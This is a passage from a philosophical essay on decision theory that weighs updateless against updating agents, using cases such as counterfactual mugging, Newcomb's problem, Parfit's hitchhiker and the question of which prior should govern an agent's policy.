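In a variant based on Siniscalchi's, she chooses between a bet that pays 1 if the ball is black or yellow, worth 7/12, and a bet that pays 1 if it is red, worth 1/4. The best plan is now to bet on red if she learns that the ball isn't yellow, and on black or yellow if she learns that it is. This plan pays 1 if the ball is red or yellow, so it is worth 2/3, and if she could commit to it, the information would be worth 1/12. But after learning that the ball isn't yellow, she would still choose the bet on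 black or yellow. She would therefore make the same bet whatever she learned, so looking is worth nothing to her.

Siniscalchi also argues that we should give people time to reconsider their preferences before we judge them. If someone knows that her later preferences will conflict with her plan, and still endorses both after reflection, telling her to be consistent only expresses a different taste. This argument defends the sophisticated agent, but it equally defends a resolute agent who reflects and decides to keep to her plans.

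A resolute agent has no reason to avoid a free signal, because she can receive the signal "11 or less" and still take A4. Ye generalizes this to the principle that an agent who is certain to follow the best available plan should always prefer more informative evidence to less, if both are free. The proof works because more informative evidence lets her match her acts to the state of the world in more ways. It doesn't require the independence axiom, so it covers people who make Allais's choices. Ahmed and Salow's Conditionality has a similar basis, but Ye's principle also ranks one source of evidence above another.

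However, Ye's principle applies only if the agent is resolute, and it doesn't show that she should be. In the example with r(p) = p², she hears "11 or less" and now values the gamble at about 1.65 and the certain million at 1. To be resolute, she must take the million, giving up about 0.65 by her present standard to follow a plan that was better by about 0.01 when she made it. Edward McClennen defends resolute choice, and Buchak has considered it. For someone who cares about the overall pattern of a plan, that pattern is the same whether or not part of the plan is already in the past. But a consequentialist thinks she should now ignore that pattern.

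### Is the better policy the rational one?

Predictors create the same conflict for agents who maximize expected utility and conditionalize. An updating agent who refuses to pay Omega $100 after tails satisfies consequentialism, because paying would gain her nothing in any outcome that is still possible, but she violates dynamic consistency. An updateless agent pays, which satisfies dynamic consistency but violates consequentialism. The theorems about these two conditions don't cover predictors.

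The most direct argument for paying Omega is that people who would pay do better on average. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz answers that this depends on whom one compares. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1 to keep a secret that would ruin his victim. He targets only people he expects to pay, but is occasionally wrong. People who would refuse are seldom blackmailed, so they do better overall. But among people he has blackmailed, those who pay lose $1 and those who refuse are ruined. Likewise, among people Omega asks to pay after tails, those who refuse end up $100 better off than those who pay.

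Schwarz grants that comparing policies matters to an engineer designing an agent, but he denies that it settles what the agent should do. An engineer must also consider environments that punish updateless agents, and might instead protect an agent from blackmail by making it proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in. Such an agent could follow CDT and still refuse to pay the blackmailer. So showing that a disposition would be good to build into an agent doesn't show that the acts it leads to are rational. Schwarz admits that he can't prove his own view of blackmail from neutral premises either.

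Paying may seem appealing partly because we imagine that the situation will recur. If refusing today makes future predictors expect a refusal, an updating agent has an ordinary reason to pay. Schwarz rules this out by stipulating that the victim will never be in a similar position again, and the counterfactual mugging needs the same stipulation to separate the two kinds of agent.

Another argument starts from the updating agent's own preferences. Before the toss, she would pay for a device that forced her to hand over the $100 on tails. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates this with Parfit's traveller, who can reach town only if the driver expects her to pay. In the desert, she would be willing to set up a bomb that would blow off her arm in town if she didn't pay. Carlsmith asks why she doesn't skip the bomb and just pay.

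DiGiovanni answers with a variant of the case in which the traveller's mother, who cares just as much about her daughter's survival, meets her and the driver in town. The driver, who is harmless, demands that the mother burn $5. Nobody would ask why the mother doesn't just burn it, because her daughter is already safe. Once in town, the traveller is in the same position, since she too can no longer affect the rescue.

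Ulysses wants his crew to tie him up because he expects the sirens to distort his judgement. The agent who faces Omega expects no such distortion, and knows she will be better informed after the toss. She wants to be bound because Omega will react to what she would do then. Her wish to be bound shows that her earlier and later preferences conflict, but not which she should act on. If she installs the device, she has no choice to make after tails, so the question does not arise.

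### Rationality at a time

The case against paying is that it helps no one in any situation the agent still thinks possible. She knows the coin landed tails, so nobody will receive $10,000. An updateless agent can reply that she also cares about how things would have gone if the coin had landed heads. If she really does, paying serves her values. The same is true if she believes the other outcomes happen somewhere, as in a universe with many copies of her. But most people who want money want to actually have it, so this reply changes the problem by giving the agent values they don't share.

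The philosopher Brian Hedden gives a more general defence of the updating agent. He thinks that standards of rationality apply to a person at a time, which philosophers call a *time-slice*. Ahmed and Salow compare an agent's time-slices to two prisoners. Each prisoner does best by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both stayed silent. Each prisoner can be rational even though the joint result is bad, and in the same way each time-slice can choose rationally even though the whole sequence of choices wastes money.

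DiGiovanni uses this idea to argue against updateless decision theory. The agent's earlier and later selves mostly share their values, but they have different evidence, and there is no privileged standpoint that both must accept. When the later self sees a million in a transparent box, she is choosing an act, not the sequence that includes the prediction. Her earlier self may bind her if it can, but an intention to take one box doesn't bind her later self, just as one person's support for a social rule doesn't oblige others to follow it.

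One objection DiGiovanni considers is that people constantly follow through on their intentions. He replies that they have usually learned nothing relevant in the meantime, or have changed what they will later want. For example, someone who has promised to keep a friend's secret will feel guilty if she tells it, so she has a present reason to keep quiet. Another objection is that the agent's later self wants the million too. It does, but once the agent can see inside the box, taking only that box can't make it any more likely to be full.

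The objection closest to updateless decision theory is that the agent is choosing a policy, and one-boxing is the policy that makes the most money. DiGiovanni replies that one-boxing makes the most money only under a prior on which the boxes' contents are uncertain, and that using this prior assumes what the updateless theorist needs to prove. This is a fair criticism, but the opposite view also assumes what it needs to prove, because anyone who insists that an act must be best by the agent's present credences has already assumed consequentialism.

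The time-slice view also leaves it unclear why an agent should conditionalize. If she can ignore an old plan for acting, she can presumably ignore an old plan for updating too. A defender can say that the agent's credences should fit the evidence she has now, whatever she used to think. But this reply needs an independent account of what evidence supports, which the theorems about plans don't provide.

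Someone who adopts the time-slice view need not follow CDT. A reader of DiGiovanni's post suggests combining the view with functional decision theory. Such an agent would take one box in the original Newcomb's problem, where she can't see inside the large box and the prediction depends on the same procedure she is now using. But she would take both boxes if they were transparent, and would refuse to pay Omega. So whether to act on updated credences is a separate question from how an act is connected to a prediction.

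### Which prior should govern the policy?

Even if an agent should follow the best policy, we need to know which credences to judge policies by. She should pay Omega according to her credences just before the toss, but refuse according to her credences just after it. An updateless theory therefore has to specify a time, or a state of knowledge, from which to evaluate policies. A natural suggestion is to go back as far as possible, since other agents may have predicted what she would do before she knew anything, or even before she existed.

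Following the best plan made in advance can go wrong when the early prior is ignorant or badly specified. Suppose an agent starts with a 10% credence that a powerful being rules the world and pays $10,000 to anyone who would burn $100 if there were no such being. She later gets conclusive evidence that there isn't one. An updating agent then keeps her $100. An updateless agent burns it, because under the original prior the policy of burning the money is worth 0.1 × $10,000 − 0.9 × $100 = $910.

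No further evidence can change what she does, because the policy already covers the case where she is certain that the being doesn't exist. If her prior of 10% was foolish, and one in a million would have been more sensible, the policy has an expected loss of nearly $100 under the better prior. An updating agent with the same foolish prior would have recovered from the mistake.

Updateless agents can still learn, as Dai's agent did when it watched balls drawn from an urn. If a prior gives the truth zero probability, an updating agent can't correct it either. The updateless agent does worse only when its act in one situation affects its payoff in another that it has since ruled out, because it still weighs that other situation by its old probability, however mistaken that was.

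The difficulty is greater if the prior includes uncertainty about mathematics. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with a distant digit of π. It asks for $100 if the digit is odd, and if the digit is even, it pays $10,000 to anyone it predicts would have paid. Before calculating the digit, the agent might give odd and even a credence of 1/2 each. When she works out that the digit is odd, she learns that it could never have been even. If she still judges policies by her earlier credences, she pays. She would refuse if her prior had already included the correct arithmetic. An agent could therefore keep making sacrifices because of mathematics she once didn't know.

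One updateless reply is to use a later prior, from a time when the agent already knew the basic facts about her world. But then it seems she could have made all her commitments at that time, with no need for an updateless theory. However, no real agent can think through every possible commitment at once, and updatelessness would let her work out years later what she would have committed to, and act accordingly. This is a good reason to want more than ordinary promises, but it doesn't determine the starting date, which must be late enough to leave out her worst mistakes and early enough that she hasn't yet learned the facts that make her refuse to pay.

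Another reply is to design the prior so that most commitments look unattractive until the agent knows more. A cautious prior might also favour deferring to her later judgement on questions where she expects to reason better. This would help with many simple errors. But in the example with the powerful being, the early prior already accounts for her knowing more later. Burning the money is still the best plan under that prior, because the reward depends on her being willing to do so after she learns the truth. To exclude such policies, the designer would have to give the being a low enough probability at the start, which requires some of the knowledge that the early prior was supposed to lack.

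The argument from binding doesn't support very early priors, because it relies on an earlier self who would have wanted to bind the later one. DiGiovanni notes that people also appeal to updatelessness where no such self existed, since nobody exists before her own birth. Schwarz describes a case in which an agent doesn't treat her own existence as settled. She is sure that having children would make her miserable, but she would rather exist in misery than not exist. She has reason to think that her father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If that theory recommended having no children, she would probably not exist, so it recommends that she have them, even though she would be happier following CDT.

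A more modest proposal is for the agent to use everything she knows now to choose a policy for the future, and to bind herself to it if she can. She would then pay Omega if she had heard of the arrangement before the toss, but not if she first heard of it after tails. She would also make no sacrifices for the sake of possibilities she had ruled out before choosing the policy. The policy she chooses still depends on when she chooses it. An artificial agent that could rewrite itself as soon as it began to run might fix its commitments when it knew least.
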